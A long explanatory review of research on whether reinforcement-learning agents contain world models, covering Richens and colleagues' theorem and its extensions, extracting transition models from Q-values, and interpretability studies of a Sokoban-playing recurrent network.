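The result is different for a myopic agent, whose goals all concern the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent's policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. For example, in an environment where every action has the same effect, every myopic policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's policy cannot rule out any value between 0 and 1.

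An observer can still learn from a myopic policy that one action leads to a room at least as often as another, as in the two-room building, but this doesn't bound either probability. To bound one, the observer needs goals that compare it with a known value, and goals involving repeated tries provide that comparison.

### An experiment with agents that broke the assumption

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, ten agents for each amount, and extracted a transition function from each policy. The average error was:

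| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The agents violated the theorem's main assumption. At every depth and after every amount of training, they failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the bound guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked well for the better-trained agents, which had a low failure rate on average. Increasing the depth beyond 100 hardly helped, probably because deeper goals reveal an agent's estimates more precisely but can't correct errors in them.

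These agents were model-based. Each estimated the transition function from its experience and planned with the estimate. The extraction procedure had access only to the policy, so the experiment fairly tests whether the procedure can recover a model that the agent has, but it provides no evidence about whether model-free training produces a model.

### Is there a model-free path to general agents?

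Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this removes a key reason for using model-free methods. In the conference poster for *General agents need world models*, they apply this conclusion to artificial general intelligence and recommend that researchers focus on learning good world models.

The theorem supports part of this. If an agent meets the standard, the transition probabilities can be recovered from its policy, however it was trained. Recovering them requires no further contact with the environment, so any method of training the agent is also a way to learn the model from the same experience. Training such an agent therefore takes at least as much experience as learning an equally accurate model, which will be a lot where the environment is hard to model.

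But an agent can meet the standard through model-free training. Suppose the robot uses Q-learning with a separate table for each goal, and its state includes a count of the pulls and openings so far. It receives a reward of 1 when it achieves the goal and 0 when it fails. With enough practice at the goal for k = 3, the value of raising the left arm approaches 0.650 and that of raising the right arm approaches 0.350. After practising every k, the robot switches arms in the right place. An observer can then work out how often the door opens, so the training has produced an implicit model, although the robot has no component that predicts the door.

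This robot never plans either. Like the Q-learner in the two-room building, it only compares stored values, and the theorem allows for that.

A separate table for every goal would be impractically large, and a useful general agent must handle goals it has never practised. Such an agent plausibly needs something more like a working model, but the theorem can't confirm this, because it assumes only that the agent succeeds and treats practised and unfamiliar goals alike. Richens and colleagues suggest that learning a few simple tasks could give an agent enough knowledge to generalise to any task. An observer could extract the model and use it to plan for a new goal, but the robot with the tables could not, because it has no way to apply what its tables imply.

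The conference proceedings list Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) as *General agents need world models*, but the paper's title now uses "contain" instead of "need". "Contain" is the better word because "need" suggests that the agent relies on the model when it acts.

### Do these goals simply ask for probabilities?

The robot's two alternatives are bets on how often the door will open. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes them this way and relates them to elicitation, the study of how to get people to reveal their probabilities. One could therefore object that the theorem nearly assumes its conclusion. An agent that bets well on every transition must have information about how likely each transition is, and it would be strange if nobody could recover that information.

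This objection is stronger because carrying out the goals takes almost no skill, as Cifuentes (2026) observes in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. There is no deadline, so the robot can wander at random until it reaches the door and pulls it. Only the first move takes any knowledge, and the robot can choose it well using arithmetic once it knows the door's probability. A robot could cook, clean and repair machines superbly and still be bad at these bets, in which case the theorem would not apply to it.

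A sympathetic reader might reasonably think that the objection limits the theorem without making it trivial.

The agent never receives or reports a probability, and the assumption concerns only how often it succeeds. Everyday choices contain similar bets. A robot that decides whether to repair a machine itself or fetch an engineer is betting on whether its repair would work. One such choice puts only a loose limit on a probability, but the limit tightens as the agent chooses well among more alternatives. Wentworth's regulator likewise had to store the exact chance of rain once it could face bets at any odds.

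Richens and colleagues expect that many other sets of tasks would give the same result, and leave finding them to future work. How much the theorem implies about real agents depends largely on whether sets of ordinary tasks also give that result.

### Agents that act at random, and simpler goals

The original theorem covers only deterministic agents, but many reinforcement learning methods produce policies that choose among actions at random. Cifuentes extends the theorem to these policies, provided that δ is below 1/2. The limit is needed because a robot that can act at random, unlike a deterministic one, could toss a coin to choose its arm. The chances of the two alternatives add up to 1, so this robot succeeds half the time at every door goal. The best possible chance is never more than 1, so the robot's failure rate is never more than 1/2, even though its choices carry no information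 about the door.

For a randomising agent, the observer looks for the k at which the left arm becomes the more likely choice. The resulting bound is looser than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, it is about 0.19 instead of 0.105 after 25 pulls, and about 0.046 instead of 0.033 after 250.

Cifuentes also narrows the range of goals that the agent must be good at. Stating "at most three openings in ten pulls" as a formal goal requires listing every order in which the openings could happen. Together, the two alternatives contain 1,024 sequences for ten pulls and over 33 million for 25. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as one opening or several failures in a row.

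If P = 0.3, the chance of one opening is 0.3, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.343, and the chance of four is 0.240. An optimal robot therefore prefers three failures to one opening, but one opening to four failures. These preferences imply that (1 − P)⁴ ≤ P ≤ (1 − P)³, so P lies between about 0.276 and 0.318. Longer runs narrow the range further, and for a deterministic agent with δ below 1/2, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n.

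The longer runs are very unlikely, however. Ten openings in a row have a chance of about six in a million, so a robot that learned only from its successes would need about 170,000 attempts on average to see one. Because the failure rate is relative, the agent still has to choose correctly between two outcomes that almost never happen. These goals are simpler to write down, but even further from anything an agent would normally practise.

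### Agents that are good on average

The original bound is useless if the agent always fails at even one goal. Nayebi replaces the worst failure rate with the average over all the door-type goals, for every transition and every k, and also allows the agent to act at random.

The main step relates the failure rate for one goal to the agent's chance of making the wrong first move. Suppose the likelier alternative has a chance of ½ + m, and the agent picks the other one with probability w. Then

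failure rate = w · 4m / (1 + 2m)

At k = 2 the more likely alternative has a probability of 0.617, so m = 0.117. A robot that raises the wrong arm 10% of the time has a failure rate of 3.8%. Mistakes raise the failure rate more when the two probabilities are further apart, so an agent with a low average failure rate rarely makes them when the probabilities aren't close. The observer can estimate P by adding up the robot's probability of raising its right arm at each k, subtracting a half from the total, and dividing by the number of pulls.

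For N pulls and an average failure rate of δ̄, the average error is at most

t/√N + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/N

Here t and c are constants that depend on which bets the analysis treats as close. One choice gives t = 1.73 and c = 0.67. With N = 1,000 and δ̄ = 0.05, the first two terms then come to about 0.13. Unlike the original bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero as the goals get deeper, because an agent with a low average failure rate may know nothing about a few transitions. The result helps explain why extraction worked in Richens and colleagues' experiment, although the goals there were slightly different.

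Cifuentes, Nayebi, and Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also have results for agents that can't see the full state, each under its own further assumptions.

### Agents that know only parts of their world

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that no realistic agent is equally competent everywhere. They prove that an agent can't have a uniform failure rate if its policy is deterministic, suboptimal and Markovian (dependent only on the goal and the current state). For any δ below 1, such an agent falls short by more than δ on some sufficiently deep goal.

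This is less damaging to Richens and colleagues' assumption than it may seem. Many deep goals require memory. For example, a robot in a hallway can't tell where to go next unless it remembers whether it has cleaned the kitchen. An agent with memory could act optimally for every goal except one, where it falls a tenth short, so its failure rate would be 0.1 at every depth. Richens and colleagues' agents have access to the whole history, and the theorem requires competence only up to a fixed depth. Such agents can therefore satisfy the assumption, though it is surely unrealistic in a large environment.

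Lu and colleagues propose to certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time. The observer offers goals such as "exactly r openings or exactly r + 1" and uses the agent's choices to calculate a range for the probability. If the true probability lies in this range, the transition passes. For transitions that pass, with δ below 1/2, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

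With P = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and n = 100, this bound is about 0.008, while the original bound is 0.071. The advantage disappears for deep goals because the second term doesn't depend on n. With δ = 0.1, the two bounds are about equal at n = 501, and the original is tighter for larger n.

The certification takes the true probability as an input, so the observer can't learn anything new about the environment from it. Lu and colleagues suggest getting the probability from a simulator or from recorded data. Their method keeps the transitions for which the agent's choices agree with the known answer, so the error was predictably low among those and high among the rest. A more informative test used a maze with 625 squares, in which the agent planned with a model it had learned from limited experience. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent reached both by nearly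 the best route, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification.

The need for outside knowledge also affects the original theorem. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false environment in which the same policy performs well. An observer who wrongly assumed that the agent was competent could mistake this environment for the real one. To check that the robot bets well on the door, the observer has to know how often the door opens, and then doesn't need the robot's answer. Richens and colleagues hope people can extract models from capable agents in fields that are poorly understood, and use the models to check whether the agents' plans are safe. In those fields, people would have to infer an agent's competence at these bets from its success at other tasks.

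An agent may also need to know only about the actions it would sensibly take. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) defines an affordance as an action that reliably does what the agent intends in a given state. Picking up a block is an affordance when the robot's hand is next to the block, but not when the hand is across the room. The paper proves that if an agent plans well with its affordances, its policy encodes a partial world model that covers only those actions.

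The theorem also covers agents that fail at some tasks. If the agent's chance of success is within 0.1 of the best possible for 95% of tasks up to depth 100, the probability that the extracted model is off by more than about 0.105 is at most 3%. But the proof assumes that failures at different tasks are independent. A robot that is wrong about the door will probably fail at several tasks that depend on it, so its failures would tend to be correlated.

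Khetarpal and colleagues instead tested whether a partial model reduces the computation needed for planning. They used a language model to predict the results of moving blocks on a simulated table. A search over every action found no reward within its limit of four simulations. When the language model first narrowed the actions to affordances, the search took 2.75 simulations on average with three blocks. This is a good reason to build partial models, but the experiments did not extract a model from an agent's policy.

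### New goals and changed environments

The theorems so far concern agents that pursue different goals in a fixed environment. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved a similar theorem in 2024 about agents that pursue a fixed goal while the environment changes. As Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety*, the agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the facts on which success depends, and the observer knows what counts as success. An experimenter changes the environment, for example by fixing some variable at a chosen value or hiding some of the agent's observations, and tells the agent about the change. If the agent does nearly as well as possible after every such change, its decisions determine an approximate causal model of the environment, including which variables affect which others. If the agent always does as well as possible, the model is exact. The theorem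 covers almost all environments of this kind, except special cases such as those in which effects exactly cancel.

The proof again relies on finding the point where the agent switches. Suppose treatment 1 cures every patient who has a certain gene and nobody else, while treatment 2 cures an unknown share of all patients. The experimenter varies the share of patients who have the gene and tells the agent each value. If an optimal agent switches to treatment 1 when this share passes 60%, then treatment 2 must cure 60% of patients.

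A causal model can contain information that a transition function lacks. Suppose fire and smoke always appear in a building together. The transition function gives the probability that both will appear after each action, which is the same whether fire causes smoke or smoke causes fire. An agent can therefore achieve every goal in that building as well as possible without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know if somebody brings in a smoke machine. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Levine's example of an agent without this knowledge is a thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, it turns up the air conditioner and makes the room colder.

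A transition function contains some causal information, because it gives the effects of the agent's actions. But Nayebi points out that even an exact transition function generally doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. In the two-room building, going left leads to room A with probability 0.8, and going right leads there with probability 0.2. Suppose the agent goes left and arrives in A. If right leads to A only on occasions when left leads to B, then going right would certainly have led to B. If right leads to A only on occasions when left does too, then going right would have led to A with probability 0.25. Both possibilities fit the same transition function, so no agent needs to distinguish them to achieve its goals in the building.

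## Do the values learned by a model-free agent already encode a model?

Richens and colleagues recover an environment's dynamics from an agent's choices, which show only which action the agent rates higher. A Q-learner also stores Q-values, which show how much higher it rates that action. In the two-room building, an observer could work backwards from a Q-value of 8.8 to a probability of 0.8, but this doesn't work in general because environments with different dynamics can produce the same Q-values.

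### Different buildings with the same values

Suppose the building has a third room, C, which pays 4, as B does. Room A still pays 10. One action leads to A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so its Q-value is

0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.0

Any other action that reaches A half the time also has a Q-value of 7.0, even if it never leads to C. The Q-value therefore determines the probability of reaching A but not the other two probabilities.

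Giving B and C different rewards would not solve the problem, because one equation still can't determine two unknown probabilities. If C's reward were 7, the action's value would be 7.6, but an action with probabilities 0.35, 0.15 and 0.5 would have the same value.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave this relation its name. They take a model to consist of a transition function and a reward function. Two models are value equivalent, for a set of policies π and a set of functions v, if both models give the same result for

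Σₐ π(a|s) · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · [ R(s,a,s′) + γ · v(s′) ]

in every state s, for every π and v in the two sets. Here v can be any rule that assigns a number to each state, such as a rough guess at the states' values. The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models remain equivalent to the true one. With 20 states, 5 actions and known rewards, 20 independent functions are enough to leave only the true model, provided that the policies between them cover every action.

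Those functions can be arbitrary, but the value functions of policies are a much narrower selection. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the correct value function for each policy in a given set. Even if the set contains every possible policy, many models usually meet this requirement. For example, if a painting on the wall changes without affecting any reward, a model can have it change in any way. The best policy in any of these models is also a best policy in the real environment, so a planner can use whichever model is easiest to learn.

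This freedom is useful to designers. In their 2020 experiments, Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models and trained some to predict next states and others to give correct updates for a chosen set of functions. Policies learned from the second kind of model did better in a four-room grid, a ball-catching game and a pole-balancing task, especially when capacity was tight. MuZero's model fits the same idea, since it does not need to predict observations either. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), the theory covers a simplified version of MuZero's loss. But in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show that losses of this family, as normally used, do not always lead to the correct model or even the correct values.

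The same freedom is an obstacle for an observer who wants to recover the dynamics, and collecting more values for the same task may not remove it. For any number of states from four upwards, there are environments whose dynamics remain undetermined whichever single reward function is used, even if the observer has the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. The three-room building, which has four states including the start, is one of them. Entering a room ends the episode, so the Q-values don't depend on the policy or the discount factor.

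### Three tasks and three probabilities

Changing the rewards does help. Suppose the agent also learns Q-values for two other tasks in the same building. In one, B pays 10 and the other rooms pay 4. In the other, C pays 10 and the other rooms pay 4. The action that was worth 7.0 in the original task is worth 5.8 and 5.2 in these. Writing p_A, p_B and p_C for the three probabilities, the observer has

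10p_A + 4p_B + 4p_C = 7.0

4p_A + 10p_B + 4p_C = 5.8

4p_A + 4p_B + 10p_C = 5.2

Adding the equations gives 18(p_A + p_B + p_C) = 18, so the probabilities add up to 1, as they should. Subtracting 4(p_A + p_B + p_C) = 4 from each equation leaves

6p_A = 3.0, 6p_B = 1.8, 6p_C = 1.2

so the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An observer who used the fact that they add up to 1 would have needed only two of the tasks.

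This can work in larger environments if the agent learns values for enough tasks. With 20 states and 5 actions, the transition function has 1,900 free numbers. A Q-learner stores 100 numbers per task, one for each pair of state and action, so with 20 tasks it stores 2,000.

### P-learning

In a longer task, arriving in a state brings an immediate reward and also the value of whatever follows. For a goal g and a next state s′, let

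M_g(s′) = r_g(s′) + γ · V_g(s′)

where r_g(s′) is the reward for arriving in s′ and V_g(s′) is the average of the agent's Q-values there, weighted by how often its policy takes each action. An observer who knows the rewards, the discount factor, the policy and the Q-values can calculate M without visiting the environment. The Bellman equation then becomes

Q_g(s,a) = Σₛ′ M_g(s′) · P(s′|s,a)

There is one such equation for each goal. Together they form a linear system:

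MP = Q

M is a matrix with a row for each goal and a column for each possible next state. P lists the unknown probabilities for one pair of state and action, and Q lists that pair's Q-values, one for each goal. M is the same for every pair. In the three-room example, its rows are (10, 4, 4), (4, 10, 4) and (4, 4, 10). The system has a unique solution if the columns of M are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

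P-learning, a method that appeared in June 2026, finds this solution by gradual correction. Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they agree with the transitions the agent experiences. P-learning keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts the estimated transitions until they agree with the Q-values:

P ← P − α · Mᵀ(MP − Q)

MP gives the Q-values that the current estimate implies, and the bracketed term is their error. Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns exchanged, turns the error in each goal's value into a correction for each next state, and α sets the step size.

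If the estimate starts at one third for each room, all three implied Q-values are 6, so the errors are −1, 0.2 and 0.8. With α = 0.005, the first update changes the estimate to about 0.363, 0.327 and 0.309. Each further update removes 18% of the remaining error, and after 20 updates the estimate for room A is 0.497.

If α is small enough, the estimate converges to

M⁺Q + (I − M⁺M)P₀

Here P₀ is the starting guess, I is the identity matrix, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which is the ordinary inverse when M has one. If the columns of M are independent, the second term is zero and exact Q-values give the true probabilities. Otherwise the procedure returns the solution closest to the starting guess. With only the first task, a starting guess of one third each gives 0.41, 0.36 and 0.36. These numbers produce the right value of 7.0 but sum to more than 1. Forcing the estimate to be a valid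 set of probabilities after every update gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The Q-value determines the 0.5, but the even split between B and C comes from the starting guess.

When there are too many states for a table, P-learning trains a neural network to predict next states. It picks a goal, a state and an action, samples possible next states from the network, and adjusts the network to reduce the mismatch with the agent's Q-values. An unbiased update requires two independent next states from the same state and action. An agent in the real world can rarely get these, but the network can generate as many as needed.

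### How many goals are enough?

In an environment with n states and random outcomes, n goals are enough for almost all choices of reward functions, meaning that rewards drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of failing. A common choice is one goal per state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there and 0 otherwise. These goals also work for almost every discount factor γ, but in one example with three states, the columns of M stop being independent when γ is exactly 1/√2 (about 0.707).

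Fewer goals are needed if each action has only a few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most N states, N − 1 goals are enough when the observer knows which states those are, and 2N − 1 are enough otherwise. A robot that can only stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring squares has N = 5, so an observer who knows these possible moves needs only four goals, however large the grid is.

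One goal can be enough if nothing is random, because the observer only has to find out which state comes next. Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already shown this by rearranging the Bellman equation for a single task:

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r(s,a)) / γ

If an action has a Q-value of 9 and an immediate reward of 0, and γ is 0.9, the next state must have a value of 10, so the observer looks for the state with that value. Small errors don't change the result if the states' values are far enough apart. With γ = 0.9 and gaps of more than 1 between values, the method finds every next state as long as the errors stay below about 0.23.

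The method fails when two states have the same value. Such ties have probability zero if the rewards are random, but designers often give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, so two squares that are each five steps from the goal have the same value. Adamczyk suggests using additional value functions to narrow down the candidates. Adding a small random amount to each state's reward removes the ties.

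In practice Q-values are never exact. If ε is the largest total error in any pair's Q-values, added up over the goals, and m is the number of actions, the total error in the recovered probabilities is at most

‖M⁺‖ · (1 + γm) · ε

The factor ‖M⁺‖ measures how much solving the equations magnifies errors, and it is large when the goals barely distinguish between states. In the three-room example, the observer divides by 6, the gap between the two rewards, so an error of 0.3 in a value becomes an error of 0.05 in a probability. If the rewards were 4.6 and 4, the observer would divide by 0.6, and the same error in the value would become an error of 0.5 in the probability.

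### Extracting models from trained agents

P-learning's developers tested it on FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares in four connected rooms. They trained deep Q-learning agents to reach certain squares, extracted a model from each agent's Q-values, and used that model to plan for two new goals. Each goal was to reach a target square while avoiding one or more squares that ended the episode without reward.

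| What happens when the agent moves | Training goals | Return on the new goals |
|---|---|---|
| It always goes the way it chose | 1 | Optimal |
| It goes the way it chose half the time, and otherwise 90° to the left or right | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| It goes the way it chose, but four squares send it to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results match the theory. The researchers had added random amounts to the rewards in the first case, and restricted the possible next states to the current square and its neighbours in the second. The third result is better than the theory guarantees, since the general theorem requires 68 goals. Most squares in that version have no randomness, which probably made the problem easier. An agent can also plan well with a model that isn't exact.

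They also tested Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. An agent learned to bring the arm's fingertip to four positions, with a reward only when the fingertip got close. Its Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. Taken alone, that figure may overstate how well the method works, because the extraction network predicts the change from the current state and starts by predicting almost no change, which is probably close to the truth over a single short time step.

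Planning is a more demanding test, because a model in which nothing moved would be useless for choosing actions. The researchers trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model for three goals that the agent had never practised. The goals were a fingertip position twice as far from the arm's base as any training goal, a specific pair of joint angles, and a specific pair of joint velocities. All three policies were close to optimal in the real simulation. The velocity result is the most surprising, because every training goal had concerned position. But an arm's velocity affects where its fingertip will go, so accurate values for reaching positions must depend on velocity too.

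Agents that performed better also yielded better models. The researchers trained ten agents at each of 42 network sizes and compared the sizes by average return and by the error of the extracted model. The rank correlation was −0.98, where −1 would mean that ranking the sizes from highest to lowest return also ranked them from lowest to highest error. The correlation between the agents' return and the return of policies trained in the extracted models for new goals was 0.95.

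This is good evidence that the extracted models depend on what the agents learned, but weaker evidence that a better model causes better performance. A larger network can estimate Q-values more accurately, which would improve both the agent's choices and anything an observer calculates from its Q-values. The comparison also covers only one environment.

### How much of the model comes from the agent?

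The observer's knowledge of the rewards is essential. Suppose the observer has the agent's Q-values but not the rewards, which may depend on the state and action in any way. For any transition function P̂, however wrong, the observer can choose rewards that make it fit:

r̂(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ · Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

*IQ-Learn* (2021) proves a closely related result for values that include a bonus for acting at random. Once the policy and the dynamics are fixed, every possible set of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function. In the three-room building, a Q-value of 7.0 would fit an action that always led to C if the reward for reaching C were 7.

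Researchers who study people face the same difficulty. Economists and computer scientists try to infer what people want from what they do, but several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, as Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, instead inferred people's beliefs about how a system responds, using tasks with known rewards. They needed more than one task, because a person's actions in a single task might fit a belief that every action leads to the best possible next state. Their method could in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too hard to recover. When 12 people played a spacecraft-landing game, the inferred beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did. Having to know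 the rewards is less of a limitation when studying an artificial agent, since its designers usually chose them.

A unique solution for P doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. With at least as many goals as states, almost any table of numbers, even random ones, has exactly one best-fitting P, though it may not be a valid set of probabilities. Savage's theorem has a similar problem, since it assigns beliefs to a consistent agent whether or not they are true. Accurate Q-values connect the extracted model to the environment. The agent has to learn them from experience, and with enough suitable goals, only the correct dynamics fit them.

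With fewer goals, assumptions built into the extraction method may fill gaps in the model. In MountainCar, where a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill, the researchers trained one agent on four positions and another on four velocities. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics, measured by squared error. The researchers suggest that agents trained on a few goals about some variables tend to encode all the variables that affect them. But any errors the two models share could also come from the extraction network, which had the same design both times. One way to check would be to repeat the extraction with a different network design and see whether the errors change.

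The researchers also describe the success on new goals as a hidden ability of the agents to generalise, which seems too generous. The Q-values contained information about the dynamics, but the researchers supplied the rewards, solved for the transition function and ran a planning algorithm on the result. The Reacher agent can't accept a target velocity and, like the Q-learner in the two-room building, only compares Q-values when it acts. P-learning uses only the network's outputs, so it can't show whether the network predicts next states when computing those outputs.

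## Do trained model-free networks build internal models and plan?

Researchers have to examine a network's activations and weights to find out whether it predicts next states while it computes its outputs. A network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is the best-studied case.

### An agent that benefits from time to think

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Standard levels are 8 by 8 squares, with four boxes and four targets. The player loses a little reward for each step, gains some for each box pushed onto a target, and gains the most for finishing the level.

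Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 of these levels with a model-free method, which makes an action more likely if it leads to more reward than the network predicted. Their network, the DRC, has a memory laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square and updates them using the numbers for that square and its eight neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, with each run called a "tick". The network is never trained to predict the next board.

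The agent solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while I2A, which has a component for simulating possible futures, solved 84%. The network must have learned a procedure that works on unfamiliar layouts, because almost every board is new and a table of stored values could not have covered them.

Guez and colleagues proposed judging planning by behaviour. An agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from little data and perform better when it has more time to compute. They tested the last of these by preventing the agent from moving for up to ten steps at the start of each level, while it continued to process the same picture. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

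Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the agent had also learned to give itself this extra time. Early in a level it often walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its reward. Making it wait six steps before acting removed about 75% of these early circles. When the researchers retrained the network with a "do nothing" action that carried a smaller penalty than moving, it replaced much of the circling with standing still.

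This behaviour suggests planning but doesn't prove it, because extra time would also help a network that doesn't plan but needs several updates to combine information from across the board.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two facts about each square:

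- Whether the agent will step onto the square later in the level and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive.
- Whether the agent will push a box off the square later and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each fact has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers know the right answers only once the level is over.

They then trained linear probes to predict these facts. A probe receives only g, the list of 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. For each possible answer k, the probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, and computes the score wₖ · g by multiplying the two lists term by term and adding the results. It predicts the answer with the highest score. With five answers, a probe has just 160 adjustable numbers.

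The correct answer for most squares is "never", so accuracy would be misleading. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 80% accurate. Bush and colleagues instead used the F1 score, which is high for an answer only if the probe finds most of the squares where that answer is correct and is usually right when it gives it. They averaged this score over the five answers, so a probe that always answered "never" would score about 0.18 out of 1.

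Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than the same kind of probe trained on the raw board. Letting a probe see a 3 by 3 block of squares helped the raw-board probes a good deal but hardly helped the activation probes, so the network stores its information about a square at that square.

Over the whole board, the probes' outputs form routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues saw these routes develop as segments grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they met. In some levels the network first laid out a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others it changed which box would go to which target.

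The researchers selected these examples, but they also report a more systematic result. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the probes' scores rose over the 15 extra ticks, meaning the plan moved closer to what the agent later did. Using similar probes, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead.

### Redirecting the agent

Bush and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the plan by changing it. To make the network represent answer k at some square, they added the probe's own weights to the activations there:

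g ← g + wₖ

This raises the probe's score for k by wₖ · wₖ, which is always positive.

The researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added "never" to squares on the short route and a direction to the first square of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tried to redirect the agent's own path in 200 levels and a box in another 200. As a control, they added random lists of numbers of similar size.

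| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random numbers, used as a control, worked about 30% of the time in most cases, though the results varied widely from one random list to another. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The probe weights still had a much larger effect, except perhaps for boxes in the first layer.

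In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on ordinary difficult levels. Their attempts to change a box's direction succeeded 49.3% of the time on average. The figure was 82.5% when they counted success in any of the three alternative directions and excluded pushes that would obviously ruin the level. The network seemed to resist pushes that would leave a box stuck against a wall, which could mean that it takes consequences into account. But the researchers also suggested a simpler explanation. They had changed the plan at only one square, and the activations at other squares still contradicted the change.

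### The mechanism in the weights

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds its plan. The 32 numbers per square in each of three layers form 96 "channels", each covering the whole board. They found that 59 of these channels hold parts of the plan, which can be read without a probe. In a "push right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means a box on that square will go right.

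The weights that connect neighbouring squares extend these routes. Leaving out turns and the details of the memory, the update for a row of squares looks roughly like this:

right(x) ← f( right(x) + w · right(x−1) + w · right(x+1) − v · down(x) + e(x) )

Here right(x) is the strength of "push right" at square x, down(x) is the strength of "push down" there, w and v are positive weights, and f keeps the result within a fixed range. The term e(x) comes from the picture of the board and is positive near boxes and targets and negative at obstacles.

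Suppose a box is on square 1 and a target is on square 4. The picture activates "push right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 3, next to the target. Positive activation then spreads to square 2 from both sides and completes the route. If square 3 is a wall instead, "push right" becomes negative at square 2, because a box there can't move right. In a simple form of backtracking, the negative value spreads back to square 1 and weakens the route at its start, so another route can take over.

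The term with v makes directions compete. In a level with two equally good routes, right then down or down then right, both were active at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within two steps. With the weights connecting the two channels removed, both routes stayed active.

Several other tests support this account:

- Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while 37 randomly chosen plan channels gave a drop of 41.3%.
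- Changing the box channels directly redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the best-case figure for the earlier probes. For the channels that hold the agent's own path, the figure was 53.2%, against 20.7% for probes.
- The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards (including the outer walls). Multiplying the route-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level, because longer routes then remained stable.

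The researchers also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other networks that they had trained separately.

### A model of the game or only a plan?

Bush and colleagues' probes show what the agent will do and where the boxes will go as a result. They don't show what would follow from a move the agent doesn't plan to make, so they don't reveal a world model in the strict sense.

The weights come closer to a transition model, because they encode that a box pushed right moves one square right unless a wall blocks it. The network applies such rules both to the route it follows and to routes it later abandons. It learned them from reward alone, without having to predict a board. But Taufeeque and colleagues claim only to have found some components of a transition model, and the mechanism they describe extends routes instead of producing the next board. The network is probably best described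 as having a plan with some of the game's rules built into its updates.

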